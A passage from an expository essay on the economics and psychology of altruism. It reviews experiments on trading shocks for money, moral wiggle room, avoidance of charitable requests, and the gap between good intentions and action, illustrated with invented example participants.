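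People's choices aren't perfectly consistent, so the model gives the probability of choosing the more painful option, 1/(1 + e^(−βV)), where a higher β means more consistent choices. If someone with these two prices and a β of 5 can earn an extra £1.20 for three extra shocks, or 40p each, she accepts 76% of the time when the shocks are her own but only 27% when they are the stranger's. As in the Zurich study, the estimates are the values that make the person's actual choices most probable.

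Taken at face value, prices of 20p and 40p imply a λ of 2, meaning that a stranger's pain counts twice as much as one's own. Researchers call this *hyperaltruism*. It would be surprising, because even the strong altruists in Zurich had a λ slightly below 1 when dividing money.

But the price may be high because people dislike money earned from someone else's pain. Clara, an invented participant, minds a shock as much as losing 30p. Her λ for a stranger is 0.5, so she minds the stranger's shock as much as losing 15p. If each pound earned from the stranger's pain is worth only 30p to her, she will ask for 50p before she allows the shock. Her prices, 30p for her own shock and 50p for the stranger's, are the averages in the table, yet she cares half as much about the stranger's pain as about her own.

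Yu and colleagues report brain scans that support this explanation. In people who charged more for a stranger's shocks than for their own, a brain region that responds to rewards responded more weakly to money earned from the stranger's pain. These people did not show correspondingly stronger responses to the pain itself. *Avoiding Pain to Others Motivates Effortful Prosocial Behavior* adds some evidence. Participants made a physical effort to spare another person shocks, although they rated that person's shocks as less unpleasant than their own.

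Caution could also lead people to require more money to shock someone else, since they can't know exactly how much the shock hurts. *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making* (Volz, Welborn et al., 2017) included choices in which another person received both the money and the shocks. Participants gave pain more weight relative to money in these choices than when they received both themselves, and about as much as when they profited from the other person's pain. A distaste for profiting from someone else's pain can't explain their reluctance in these choices, because the person who was shocked received the money.

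### Where the extra concern disappears

The basic finding has held up fairly well. Crockett's team found it again in the placebo groups of two drug trials, where people gave up about 10p more to prevent a stranger's shock than their own, according to *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*. Volz and colleagues, a separate group, reproduced it with 63 participants. *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* found it even in an online version with imaginary shocks and money. People chose fewer shocks and less money in 46% of trials when the shocks were for someone else and in 37% when they were for themselves.

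However, people are much less generous when they suffer the pain themselves. Volz and colleagues also asked participants to take shocks so that another person would receive money. Participants accepted some of these offers, but far fewer than when they kept the money, and fewer than when they profited from the other person's shocks. An ordinary λ below 1 can explain this. If Clara would take a shock for 30p of her own and her λ is 0.5, she will take the same shock for the stranger only if the stranger receives at least 60p.

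The extra concern for others also depends on whether people are making money or protecting it. In *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference* (Zhang, Ni and Li, 2025), 80 participants weighed electric shocks against gaining money and against losing it. They spared others more than themselves when they stood to gain money, but not when they were trying to avoid losing it. In a second study, the hormone oxytocin restored the difference for losses and made participants more likely to see the task as harming someone. Whether a choice feels like profiting from harm may matter as much as how bad the harm is.

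At the end of Crockett's experiment, the deciders could donate some of their winnings to charity, and on average they gave 20%. They had put a higher price on a stranger's pain than on their own, but they kept most of the money when nobody in the room would be hurt.

### One mouse or five

In the choices so far, helping someone else meant giving up money or comfort. Philosophers also use dilemmas in which the chooser has nothing to gain. In the best known, the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one other person or, in another version, pushes a bystander into its path. Saving the five produces the better outcome but requires the chooser to cause a death.

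Researchers can't stage a real trolley dilemma with people, so *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) used mice. Its 208 participants first answered hypothetical dilemmas about people. They then chose whether to let five mice in one cage receive an electric shock or press a button to send it to a single mouse in another. Some participants only imagined this choice, while others believed it was real, although no mouse received a shock.

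People's answers to the dilemmas about humans did not predict whether they pressed the button for real. Participants were also about twice as likely to leave the five mice to the shock when the choice was hypothetical. The Association for Psychological Science's *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations* describes this as a shift from absolute principles towards outcomes when the choice is real. In Medical Xpress' *People make different moral choices in imagined versus real-life situations* (2018), Bostyn suggests that people answering a hypothetical question can pick the most socially acceptable option because they don't have to live with the result. Those who pressed the button often seemed apologetic afterwards.

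These are separate findings, and one is better supported than the other. Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, point out that Bostyn and colleagues changed the victims to mice and the harm to a shock. Someone could consistently refuse to kill one person to save five and still redirect a shock between mice, so the failure to predict real choices may reflect these changes. Comparing the imagined and real mouse choices avoids this problem, since the victims and the harm were the same.

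It is also unclear which choice shows more concern for the mice. A participant presses the button when 4λS > d, where λ is the weight she gives a mouse's pain, S is how bad one shock is for a mouse, and d is her dislike of causing harm herself. Someone who cares deeply about mice may refuse because her d is even larger, while someone who hardly cares may press because her d is zero.

Hypothetical answers did predict some of what people thought and felt about the real choice, so they may reveal values a person really has, even if those values don't determine what she does.

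### How one person can seem both kind and callous

A small change may be enough to make the same person look generous in one experiment and selfish in another, as Clara's preferences show. She minds a shock to herself as much as losing 30p, has a λ of 0.5 for strangers, and values each tainted pound at 30p.

| Offer | Value to Clara of accepting | Cost to Clara of accepting | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
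| 40p for taking a shock | 40p | 30p | Accepts |
| 40p for giving a stranger a shock | 12p | 15p | Refuses |
| £1 for giving a stranger a shock | 30p | 15p | Accepts |
| A shock for her and 40p for a stranger | 20p | 30p | Refuses |
| Taking the place of a stranger who would feel the shock three times as strongly | 45p | 30p | Accepts |

The second choice makes her look more concerned about the stranger than about herself. The third makes her look willing to hurt people for a small sum, and the last resembles what Batson's volunteers did. The sum at stake matters most in the middle rows. FeldmanHall's participants could multiply each pound they kept by up to ten, so many may have kept money they would have given up if the reward had been smaller.

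How altruistic people seem also depends on what their behaviour is compared with. FeldmanHall's participants gave up an average of 37p per decision, and Crockett's gave up 40p to prevent a stranger's shock. The shocks and payments differed too much for an exact comparison, but the sums are similar. FeldmanHall's participants looked callous beside people who had promised nearly everything, while Crockett's looked kind because they would pay only 20p to spare themselves.

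People's choices may also depend on what happens if they do nothing. In FeldmanHall's experiment, the stranger received the strongest shock unless the participant paid, so keeping the money could feel like declining to help. Zhang, Ni and Li cite earlier work in which people were more generous when researchers described the selfish option as harming others rather than as not helping them. Crockett's results suggest that the default matters less. People asked for 10p more to add a shock than they would pay to prevent one, but this was equally true of shocks to themselves, so it need not come from a sense of moral responsibility.

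FeldmanHall's participants held themselves more responsible for the pain than they held the experimenter or the victim, but those who felt most responsible did not keep significantly less money.

Clara's fixed preferences can't account for all of this, because a change of wording or a similar taste in magazines wouldn't change any row of her table. Other people may also combine the same concerns differently. Volz and colleagues found no correlation between how strongly participants avoided profiting from another person's pain and how willing they were to suffer for another person's profit. Someone who turns down a large sum to spare a stranger pain may refuse even a modest shock to earn the stranger money, and a single number for how much she cares about others wouldn't reflect this difference.

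## Avoiding the request, the facts and the feeling

In most of the experiments described so far, people could not avoid the decision, and they knew how it would affect the other person. In daily life, people can more easily avoid both the request and the facts. A shopper can use a different door from the one where a collector is standing, and a diner can choose not to read about how farmers keep pigs. Some people give when asked but also try to avoid being asked, so an observer who sees only their gifts may overestimate how much they care.

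### Leaving the other person's payoff hidden

In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) let players in a dictator game avoid learning how their choice would affect someone else. Each player chose between A, which paid her $6, and B, which paid her $5. The anonymous recipient's payoff depended on which of two situations applied.

| Player's choice | Interests conflict: player, recipient | Interests align: player, recipient |
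|---|---|---|
| A | $6, $1 | $6, $5 |
| B | $5, $5 | $5, $1 |

*Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) describes an experiment in which players chose how much money they and a recipient would get. When players knew that their interests conflicted with the recipient's, 74% took $5 instead of $6 so that the recipient would get $4 more. In another version, players knew only that there was an even chance of a conflict, and could click a button to find out whether there was one. Clicking was free, but 44% didn't do it, and 86% of those players took the $6. Among players who clicked and found a conflict, only 25% took it. *Moral wiggle room* is the freedom that such uncertainty gives people to act selfishly without feeling selfish, and *wilful ignorance* is the choice not to find out.

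Concern for payoffs alone can't explain this. A player who takes the $6 without looking gives the recipient $3 on average, so her utility is 6 + 3λ. If she looks and then always picks the better option for the recipient, she averages $5.50 and the recipient always gets $5, so her utility is 5.5 + 5λ. Looking is better if λ is above 0.25, the same threshold above which she would choose B if she knew about the conflict. So if players cared only about payoffs, everyone who would share when they know the facts would also click the button.

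The results make more sense if some players feel guilty when they take the $6 knowing that it hurts the recipient, but not when they take it without knowing whether it does. Four invented players would then behave as follows.

| Player | λ | Guilt, in dollars | Known conflict | Payoffs hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helen | 0.4 | 0 | Shares | Looks |
| Max | 0.1 | 1 | Shares | Takes $6 without looking |
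| Rosa | 0 | 1.5 | Shares | Takes $6 without looking |
| Ivan | 0 | 0 | Takes $6 | Takes $6, with no reason to look or not to |

Max and Rosa make the same choices, although Max gives the recipient's welfare some weight and Rosa gives it none. Sharing in plain view can therefore make λ look larger than it is, but we can't conclude that people who avoid the facts have a λ of zero.

Dana and colleagues conclude that many players share mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. Spiekermann and Weiss suggest instead that some people think fairness requires a sacrifice only when they know it will help. On that view, players who choose not to find out whether it would help are following their own standard of fairness.

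However, people tend to favor the standard of fairness that benefits them. In an ultimatum game that Spiekermann describes, proposers could divide $10 equally, keep $8, or toss a coin to decide between the two. The proposers stood to gain from the coin toss, and 81% of them called it fair, compared with 51% of the receivers.

### How many people choose not to know

The basic result is well established. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment on *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed it in a double-blind experiment. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by choice*, combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants in experiments of this kind. They found that 40% of people avoided the information, and that altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid it than when everyone was informed. Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*,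 by two members of the team, reports a fall from 55% to 39%. With the original payoffs, a fall of this size would cost each recipient whose interests conflict with the player's about 62 cents on average, while each player would gain about 16 cents.

People who chose to look were about 7 points more likely to share than people whom the researchers had simply informed. From these figures we can roughly estimate what 100 people would do in a conflict:

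- About 37 look and then share.
- About 18 would share if someone told them the facts, but don't look.
- About 45 take the money whether they know or not.

It is harder to say why the 18 don't look. The article argues that if laziness, confusion or indifference were the only causes, people who looked would be no more generous than people in general. But indifference could explain why those who look are more generous, because someone who plans to take the money regardless has no use for the information. It can't explain why fewer people share overall, since indifferent people would not have shared anyway.

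Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, tested the role of self-image directly, with 4,626 participants. In one version of their game, the player's own money was at stake. In the other, the money went to a third person, so the player had no selfish choice to excuse. People still avoided the information, at 66% to 81% of the rate in the first version. Image concerns therefore explained at most 19% to 34% of the avoidance. Other causes included laziness, inattention, confusion and a dislike of deciding between two people's interests.

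If 40 people in 100 stay ignorant, roughly 8 to 14 of them do so to protect their self-image. Some of the rest may still have welcomed the excuse once they had it. Others were probably confused. In the original experiment, 14% of the players who didn't look chose B, which cost them $1 and gave the recipient no more on average.

How often people avoid information also depends heavily on the design of the screen. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) reports rates of ignorance from 16% to 73% across 14 articles, with a median of 44%. In one experiment, ignorance fell sharply when players had to choose actively between looking and not looking, and fell further when the information was shown unless they declined it. Inattention could explain this, but an active choice also makes the excuse of not knowing harder to believe. In some studies, however, people stayed ignorant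 even when it cost them money, which is hard to attribute to laziness.

### Paying to leave the game

Some people will also pay to avoid the decision itself. In 2006 Dana, Cain and Dawes offered players $9 to leave a $10 dictator game before the recipient heard about it. Vu and Molho report in *Reluctant altruism* (2025) that 40% accepted. A player who left got $9 and the recipient got nothing. By staying, she could have kept all $10, which is better for a selfish person, or kept $9 and given $1, which is better for anyone who cares about the recipient or dislikes inequality. A utility function that depends only on the two payoffs, and rises with the player's own, can't explain why she left.

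Almost nobody left when the recipient would receive any gift without learning there had been a game. The players who paid to leave were evidently worried about what the recipient would think or feel. They may have wanted to protect their reputation, spare the recipient disappointment, or both.

*From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) describes a related experiment by Lazear, Malmendier and Weber (2012). Some people shared when they had to play the dictator game, but avoided it when they could take the full sum without playing. In an ordinary dictator game, these *reluctant sharers* look generous because they cannot opt out.

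### A knock at the door

A fundraiser's visit gives people a similar choice. For *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012) sent fundraisers to 7,668 households near Chicago to collect for either a well-regarded local children's hospital or a hurricane research centre in another state. Some households had no warning. Others found a flyer on the doorknob the day before, usually with the hour of the visit, and some of these flyers had a box to tick if the household didn't want to be disturbed.

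The warning separates two motives for giving. It should raise donations from people who enjoy giving, since they can make sure they are at home, and lower donations from people who give only because they find it hard to refuse, since they can stay away from the door.

Without a flyer, 41% of households opened the door. The plain flyer reduced this to about 37%, and the flyer with a box reduced it to about 32%. The plain flyer did not clearly change how many people gave, perhaps because willing givers stayed home for the visit while reluctant ones avoided it. The box reduced the number of givers by 28% for the hospital and 40% for the research centre, and almost all of this fall was in gifts of $10 or less. Only one household donated by post or online, so people who avoided the fundraiser were not giving in another way instead.

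Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. In the raw figures, slightly more households gave to the hospital when they received a flyer with the box than when they received no flyer. The fall in giving appears only after adjusting for the fundraiser, time and place, and it is not statistically significant for the hospital alone. A flyer announcing an unpaid ten-minute survey also reduced door-opening by about as much as the plain charity flyer did, which suggests that people avoid callers in general.

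DellaVigna and colleagues used the results to estimate a utility function that includes a cost for refusing a fundraiser in person, which they put at about $3.75 for the hospital and $1.44 for the research centre. They also estimated that three-quarters of the people they approached felt no altruism towards these charities, and that half of the donors would have preferred to avoid the fundraiser. People who gave nothing may still have supported other causes.

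Even a reluctant donor may care somewhat about the charity, and pressure to give may work on her only because she does. Suppose the discomfort of facing a fundraiser falls steadily from $3.75 for giving nothing to zero for giving $10. Each dollar given then relieves 37.5 cents' worth of discomfort. A woman who doesn't care about the hospital will keep her money, because a dollar is worth more to her than the relief. But a woman who values each dollar the hospital receives at 70 cents will give $10 to a fundraiser, because that value and the relief together exceed a dollar. She will give nothing if left alone.

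### Two doors in Boston

In *Avoiding the Ask* (2017), Andreoni, Rao and Trachtman tried to separate the effect of being asked to give from that of having the chance to give. They placed Salvation Army collectors, who ring a bell beside a red kettle before Christmas, at one or both main doors of a supermarket near Boston. Sometimes the collectors only rang the bell and avoided eye contact. At other times they greeted each shopper and said, "Please give today." Shoppers could put money in the kettle either way.

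Few shoppers avoided a collector who stayed silent. When a collector stood at only one door and asked aloud for donations, nearly a third of the people who would have used that door went in or out another way. Yet asking also increased the number of givers and the total donated by 45% to 69%.

The request told shoppers nothing new about the charity, and a completely selfish shopper could have ignored it. Andreoni and colleagues conclude that being asked arouses empathy. They compare people who avoid being asked to dieters who stay away from chocolate cake because they know seeing it would tempt them. But refusing someone who is looking at you can also be embarrassing, whether or not you feel any empathy. Andreoni and colleagues acknowledge that the model of social pressure from the Chicago experiment could explain their results too.

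The donations don't show whether the people who avoided the collector would otherwise have given. Suppose 100 shoppers head for each door and a third of those heading for a lone collector avoid her. Then 67 people pass her, compared with 200 when both doors have a collector. Adding the second collector should have tripled the number of givers if the avoiders would have given as often as everyone else, and doubled it if none of them would have given. The number rose by only 65% to 80%, so some givers must have gone out of their way to find the lone collector. If many did, the avoiders could have been as likely to give as anyone else, but if only a few did, most of the avoiders would probably have refused.

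The experiment had only 16 blocks of about an hour and a half, and the researchers had overlooked a third door that shoppers were using. *Fair Weather Avoidance* (Trachtman, Steinkruger and colleagues, 2014), a replication by an overlapping team, supports the main finding but suggests a smaller effect. Young men sold $1 charity pins at one of two supermarket doors in Anchorage, Alaska. On three days with normal weather, the share of shoppers entering by the other door rose from 48.8% to 53.8% when a seller was present, so about one in ten of those who would have met him avoided him. On a fourth day, at about −18°C, there was no clear avoidance. That day included only one hour with a seller, but it suggests that the wish to avoid him was not very strong.

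### The effort of feeling

People may avoid empathy even when nobody asks them for money. In *Empathy Is Hard Work* (2019), the psychologist Daryl Cameron and his colleagues asked participants to choose repeatedly between two decks of cards with photographs of people. One deck required them to describe the person's appearance, and the other required them to try to feel what the person was feeling. Across 11 studies with 1,204 participants, people chose the empathy deck only about 35% of the time. They found empathizing more effortful and unpleasant than describing appearance, and thought they were worse at it.

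Participants avoided the empathy deck even when the people in the photographs were smiling, so a wish to escape distress can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers told participants that they were good at empathising, they no longer preferred the other deck.

We can learn little about λ from these choices, because feeling empathy did nothing for the people in the photographs. Someone who cares deeply about refugees could reasonably choose the easier deck if choosing the harder one won't help any refugees. In real life, though, people who avoid feeling empathy may also never notice that someone needs help.

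In *Prosocial Apathy for Helping Others When Effort Is Required* (2017), Patricia Lockwood and her colleagues studied effort that did benefit someone. Participants could squeeze a handgrip to earn rewards for themselves or for another person. They were less willing to choose very hard squeezes for the other person than for themselves, and they used less force when they did. A λ below 1 can explain the first result. The second suggests that agreeing to help and trying hard to help may be partly separate.

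In later experiments, reported in *Motivational Effects on Empathic Choices*, Ferguson, Cameron and Inzlicht (2020) found that people chose empathy more often when they were paid to. Their earlier reluctance therefore came at least partly from the demands of empathising, not from an inability to do it.

In *Caring Is Costly* (2022), Scheffer, Cameron and Inzlicht found that people also avoided compassion, which means feeling warmth and concern for someone without having to share their pain. They rated compassion as more mentally taxing than empathy, and avoided it less for people close to them. The people we are most likely to help may therefore also be the ones whose feelings are easiest for us to consider.

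### Pressure or concern?

This avoidance might mean that much apparent altruism is only a response to pressure. When people can easily avoid a request, or avoid learning that they are harming someone, many stop giving. The small gifts that disappeared in Chicago and the players who paid $1 to leave a game both fit this view.

Avoidance might also mean that people feel a pull towards helping, since they would have nothing to escape if they didn't care. Ivan can walk past a collector without discomfort, so he has no reason to avoid her, and people who do avoid her are not like him. But Rosa also has a reason to avoid the collector, although she cares only about feeling guilty. She resembles the finder who returns a wallet only to avoid feeling like a thief.

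How people act when they can escape is better evidence of concern than whether they wish to escape. Helen looks at the payoffs and then shares, and some shoppers in Boston went out of their way to give. Most of the students who felt similar to Elaine offered to take her shocks when they could have left.

The same people may also tend to feel both guilt and concern. Vu and Molho describe an experiment in which 7,978 people from 20 countries made choices with the payoffs visible and with them hidden. Altruistic choices were, on average, 20 percentage points less common when the payoffs were hidden. People who were more prone to guilt than to shame were more altruistic in every condition, even when the payoffs were hidden, but they also showed a larger drop. If they had all been like Rosa, they would have taken the money whenever they could avoid knowing the consequences. Some may have felt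 guilty about not looking, so the result doesn't prove that they cared about the recipient. Still, it is a reason not to assume that people who avoid a request care less than those who calmly refuse it.

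## Good intentions that are not carried out

Some people want to help, don't try to avoid the request, and still don't help. In *The paradox of knowing*, Dunning (2013) describes a study in which students predicted whether they would buy a daffodil in an upcoming charity drive for the American Cancer Society. 83% said they would, and the students expected 56% of their peers to do so, but 43% bought one. So at least 48% of those who expected to buy a daffodil did not.

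### Wrong forecasts and abandoned plans

Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, asked whether people think themselves kinder than others because they are too cynical about others or too generous about themselves. Across four studies, people were mostly too generous about themselves. In one study, students predicted that they would give about half of a $5 fee to charity and that others would give $1.80. Students who were given the chance to donate gave an average of $1.53, according to Cornell University News Service's *Americans aren't as nice as they think they are* (2001). The donations totaled $19.89, which implies that only 13 students made the real choice, but the other studies had similar results.

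These two results may have different causes. Students deciding what to do with $5 had little chance to forget a plan or run into an obstacle, so the forecasts were probably wrong about what people would want to do with the money. A student who didn't buy a daffodil may have wanted one all along but left her purse at home. What a student did with the $5 is therefore good evidence of her λ, but not buying a daffodil is poor evidence of it.

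Another experiment supports the idea that people misjudge their own priorities. Students could take a tedious task or an easier one, leaving the other for either another student or a ten-year-old girl. Many predicted that they would take the tedious task, especially to spare the girl. Most of those who faced the real choice took the easier one, and they were just as likely to do so when the tedious task would go to the girl.

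People also expect circumstances to affect others more than themselves. Dunning describes a study in which participants said they were about 90% likely to help pick up a spilled jigsaw puzzle, whether alone or in a group of three. They predicted that 72% of other people would help when alone and 50% would help in a group. The actual rates were 50% and 23%.

People make a similar error when they predict whether they will donate blood. *On the psychology of self-prediction* (Poon, Koehler and Buehler, 2014) describes earlier research in which students forecast whether they would give blood at a campus clinic about two weeks later. Their forecasts closely followed the strength of their intentions. Only 20% of the students gave blood, and stronger intentions raised the actual rate by less than the forecasts implied. In their own studies of household projects and leisure plans, Poon and colleagues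 found that asking people to think about obstacles first did not make their forecasts more realistic. People seem to know that obstacles exist but still rely too heavily on how much they want to act.

This optimism is not universal. Dunning reports that at a summer school on Mallorca, children from Britain and other individualist countries gave away far fewer sweets than they had forecast, while children from Spain and other more collectivist countries gave as many as they had forecast. People can also be too pessimistic about themselves. In a study by Bø and Sjåstad, whose abstract appears in *Published in JESP* (Urban, 2024), one group predicted how much they would cheat on a maths task, and a comparable group who did the task cheated much less. A different cheating task showed no such difference.

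### Measuring the gap

Psychologists measure the intention-action gap by sorting people according to whether they intended to act and whether they did. For example, they might ask 200 people whether they intend to give blood next month, then check who did.

| | Gave blood | Did not give blood | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended to | 64 | 56 | 120 |
| Did not intend to | 6 | 74 | 80 |

In this example, 120 people intended to give and 56 of them did not, so the gap between intention and action is 47%. Only six people gave without intending to. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) reports the same imbalance in real data and calls people who intend to act but don't "inclined abstainers".

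*Beyond the cross-section* (Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis in which 46% of people who intended to exercise did not. *From Intention to Enactment*, a 2026 study of 1,670 students, found a 35% mismatch between intention and action for regular exercise. About three-quarters of the mismatches were students who intended to exercise but did not. However, the students reported their own activity, and the study compared their intentions with their current activity rather than what they did later.

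How important intentions look depends on the statistic used. In the table, the correlation between intending and giving is 0.47, so intention accounts for only 22% of the variation in giving. Yet intenders were seven times as likely to give as everyone else. Sheeran and Webb's average correlation of 0.53, from 422 studies, is therefore compatible with many people failing to act on their intentions.

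Some of the gap comes from poor measurement. Jekauc and colleagues point out that researchers often ask about a general intention, such as exercising regularly for six months, and then record what happened in a single week. Measured this way, someone who intends to volunteer this year could be counted as failing to act on her intention because she didn't volunteer in March.

### Stronger intentions, smaller changes in behaviour

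A correlation can't show that intentions cause actions, because a third factor, such as living near a clinic, might encourage both. Experiments can avoid this by strengthening the intentions of randomly chosen participants and comparing their later behavior with that of the other participants. Webb and Sheeran combined 47 such experiments in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006). *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change* (Conner and Norman, 2025) compares their results with those of two newer meta-analyses, one by Rhodes and Dickau and the other by McDermott and colleagues (2016). The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

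| Meta-analysis | Experiments | Change in intention | Change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and Sheeran, 2006 | 47, on various behaviours | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Rhodes and Dickau, 2012 | 11, on exercise | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| McDermott and colleagues, 2016 | 25, on exercise and diet | 0.64 | 0.41 |

Changing what people intend seems to change what they do, but only by a third to two-thirds as much. Even this may overstate the effect of intentions, because Webb and Sheeran also found 15 experiments that hardly changed intentions (0.07) but still changed behaviour by 0.20, perhaps by making people more confident that they could act.

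Much of the research on the gap between intention and action concerns exercise, diet and other health behaviour, where people who don't follow through mainly harm themselves. The gap is therefore not limited to altruistic intentions.

### Why people don't follow through

People sometimes fail to carry out a good intention because they forget it, as when a man sets aside tins for a food bank and drives off without them. Sheeran and Webb describe an experiment in which 8% of healthy young participants forgot to do something they had intended to do just five seconds earlier. The figure rose to 24% when their attention was divided.

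Forgetting does more damage when people put things off because they expect to remember. Suppose a woman receives a letter asking her to spend five minutes earning money for a charity. The benefit to the charity is worth 4 to her (λB in the simple model). The effort of replying would reduce her utility by 3 tonight, when she is tired, but by only 1 at the weekend. She would gain 1 by replying now and 3 by replying later, so if she is sure she will remember, she waits. If her real chance of remembering is one in four, waiting is worth only 0.75 on average, and three times out of four the charity gets nothing. If the deadline were midnight, she would reply tonight and gain 1.

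In *Procrastination and the Non-Monotonic Effect of Deadlines on Task Completion*, Knowles, Servátka and colleagues (2021) tested this idea with 3,276 people from the New Zealand electoral roll. The researchers sent each person a letter promising to give $10 to World Vision or the Salvation Army if the person completed a five-minute online survey.

| Deadline | Letters delivered | Replies | Rate |
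|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 1,063 | 70 | 6.6% |
| One month | 1,066 | 59 | 5.5% |
| None | 1,070 | 89 | 8.3% |

Knowles and colleagues suggest that people take a month's deadline as permission to procrastinate. The difference between one week and one month is only 11 replies, which could easily be chance. The advantage of no deadline over a month is more convincing. Most of it came from prompt replies, perhaps because a distant deadline made the task seem less urgent than no deadline did. Only three people replied after more than a month, so the advantage didn't come from people remembering eventually.

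More than nine in ten people never replied, and many of them probably never intended to, so the evidence about unfulfilled intentions is indirect. Deadlines also don't always matter. Knowles and colleagues cite a field experiment in which past donors to a Danish charity tended to give promptly or not at all, whatever the deadline.

Small hassles can keep people from acting on good intentions, and they can matter more than the strength of an appeal. A willing blood donor may give up when she finds that the clinic closes before she finishes work. In an experiment that Poon and colleagues describe, telling people that their help with a student's online survey was crucial, rather than just useful, strengthened their intentions but had little effect on how many took part. A reminder just before the survey began raised participation substantially, although people who knew they would get one hardly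 raised their forecasts of whether they would take part.

**Competing goals.** A volunteer promises to spend Saturday at a shelter, but on Friday her employer offers her an extra shift. If she needs the money, the cost of helping rises from, say, 5 to 20, which is more than her λB of 10. Unlike the man who forgot his tins, she has changed her plan for a reason she might still endorse a year later. Competing goals may also explain why intentions predict behaviour less well among poorer people. Conner and Norman suggest the same goal is harder to reach for people with less time, money and opportunity.

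People may fail to carry out good intentions because they hold them weakly. A student who agrees to join a bone marrow register after a moving talk may feel differently by the next morning. Conner and Norman (2022), in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, report that the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 among people whose intentions stayed stable and 0.27 among those whose intentions changed. Intentions are also more likely to lead to action when people feel morally obliged to act or expect to regret not acting. If the student's intention fades within a day, her agreement may be a poor guide to what she values.

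### Organ donation

Many people who support organ donation have not registered as donors, even though agreeing to donate after death requires almost no sacrifice. According to the US Health Resources and Services Administration, about 90% of American adults support organ donation but only about 60% have signed up.

One possible explanation is that people stay with the default, which is what happens if they do nothing. In *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, Johnson and Goldstein (2003) asked people online to imagine moving to a new state and deciding whether to be an organ donor. When people had to opt in, 42% agreed to donate. When they were donors unless they opted out, 82% remained donors. When they had to choose with no default, 79% agreed, which suggests that having to opt in holds back people who are willing to donate. The difference between countries was even larger. Under an opt-in system,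 12% of Germans were registered, while more than 99% of Austrians counted as consenting under an opt-out system.

People who have never heard of their country's organ donation register reveal no preference about donating, but they count as consenting under an opt-out system and as not consenting under an opt-in one. Austria's higher consent rate under its opt-out system therefore doesn't show that Austrians care far more about patients who need transplants.

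It is much less clear that opt-out laws produce more transplants. *The Impact of Presumed Consent Legislation on Cadaveric Organ Donation* (Abadie and Gay, 2006) estimated that opt-out laws raised donation by 25% to 30%, after accounting for other differences between countries. But *Comparison of organ donation and transplantation rates between opt-out and opt-in systems* (Arshad, Anderson and Sharif, 2019) found no significant difference in deceased donation across 35 countries. *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (Dallacker and colleagues, 2024) followed five countries that changed their laws and found no increase. This last result is the most informative because it compares each country with itself. One likely reason for the lack of an increase is that doctors often still ask the family, who may be less willing to agree if the dead person never made an active choice.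 Hospitals also need the staff and procedures to identify donors in time.

### Plans and reminders

An *if-then plan*, which psychologists call an implementation intention, links an action to a particular moment, as in "If I finish lunch on Tuesday, then I will walk to the blood clinic." The moment serves as a cue, so the person doesn't have to remember the intention unprompted or decide again when to act. Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006) combined 94 tests in *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement* and found that these plans improved goal achievement by an average of 0.65 standard deviations, nearly twice the effect on behaviour that Webb and Sheeran found for strengthening intentions.

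Planning when to act doesn't always help people follow through in daily life. Carrera and colleagues (2018), in *The limits of simple implementation intentions*, asked some of 877 gym members to plan the days and times they would exercise over the next two weeks. These members went no more often than those who made no plan, although most of them thought that planning helped. Planning may help more with a single act, such as one blood donation, than with a repeated one. It also can't help someone who never wanted to act.

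Reminders address forgetting more directly. Knowles and colleagues describe an experiment by Dmitry Taubinsky in which people signed up to complete a survey later for their own benefit. Without reminders, 59% of those with a two-day deadline completed it, compared with 42% of those who had 21 days. Reminders raised completion by 15 percentage points for the short deadline and 31 points for the long one, nearly eliminating the difference.

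Charities' attempts to prompt donors have had mixed results. Sonntag and Zizzo found that reminders reduced inattention to charitable giving, but weekly reminders worked no better than monthly ones. In another study, adding "now is the time to give" to a fundraising letter did not raise donations. Donors who have forgotten may need a well-timed prompt more than a sense of urgency.

### When a reminder turns a non-giver into a giver

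A simple reminder doesn't make giving cheaper or provide new information about the people in need. If a woman gives after receiving one, the most natural explanation is that she already cared enough to give but had not thought of it at a convenient moment. In that case, an observer could have inferred little about her λ from her earlier failure to give.

But a reminder can also pressure a reluctant donor into giving, much as a fundraiser at the door does. Pressure to be kind can't fully explain why reminders work, though, because they also worked in Taubinsky's study, where participants were completing a task for their own benefit.

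What a person forgets may also reflect what they value. Parents rarely forget to collect their children from school, and someone who cares deeply about a charity is probably more likely to remember its letter. Not giving is therefore weak evidence of a low λ if the person had no reminder, and stronger evidence if they had one.

Suppose 100 people receive a request to give. Fifty would give if they thought of it at a good moment, and the other 50 would not give in any case. Without a reminder, 40% of the willing people think of it in time, so 20 give, and 30 of the 80 who don't give (38%) were willing. If a reminder raises the share of willing people who think of it in time to 90%, 45 give, and 5 of the 55 who don't (9%) were willing.

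The gap between intention and action supports part of Stigler and Becker's view, since two people with the same concern for others may give very different amounts if one keeps a diary and the other loses letters. But forgetfulness can't explain the differences between the students in Zurich, who chose between two payments on the spot and had nothing to remember.

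## Which preferences count as a person's own

Walter, an invented commuter, tells his friends that everyone should support a charity that buys medicine for people in poor countries. Every morning he passes its collection box at the station and puts nothing in. Suppose that giving $5 would lower his welfare by 5 units and raise a patient's by 50. In the simple model, he has reason to give if λ, the weight he puts on the patient's welfare, is above 0.1. At least three accounts of his values fit what he does.

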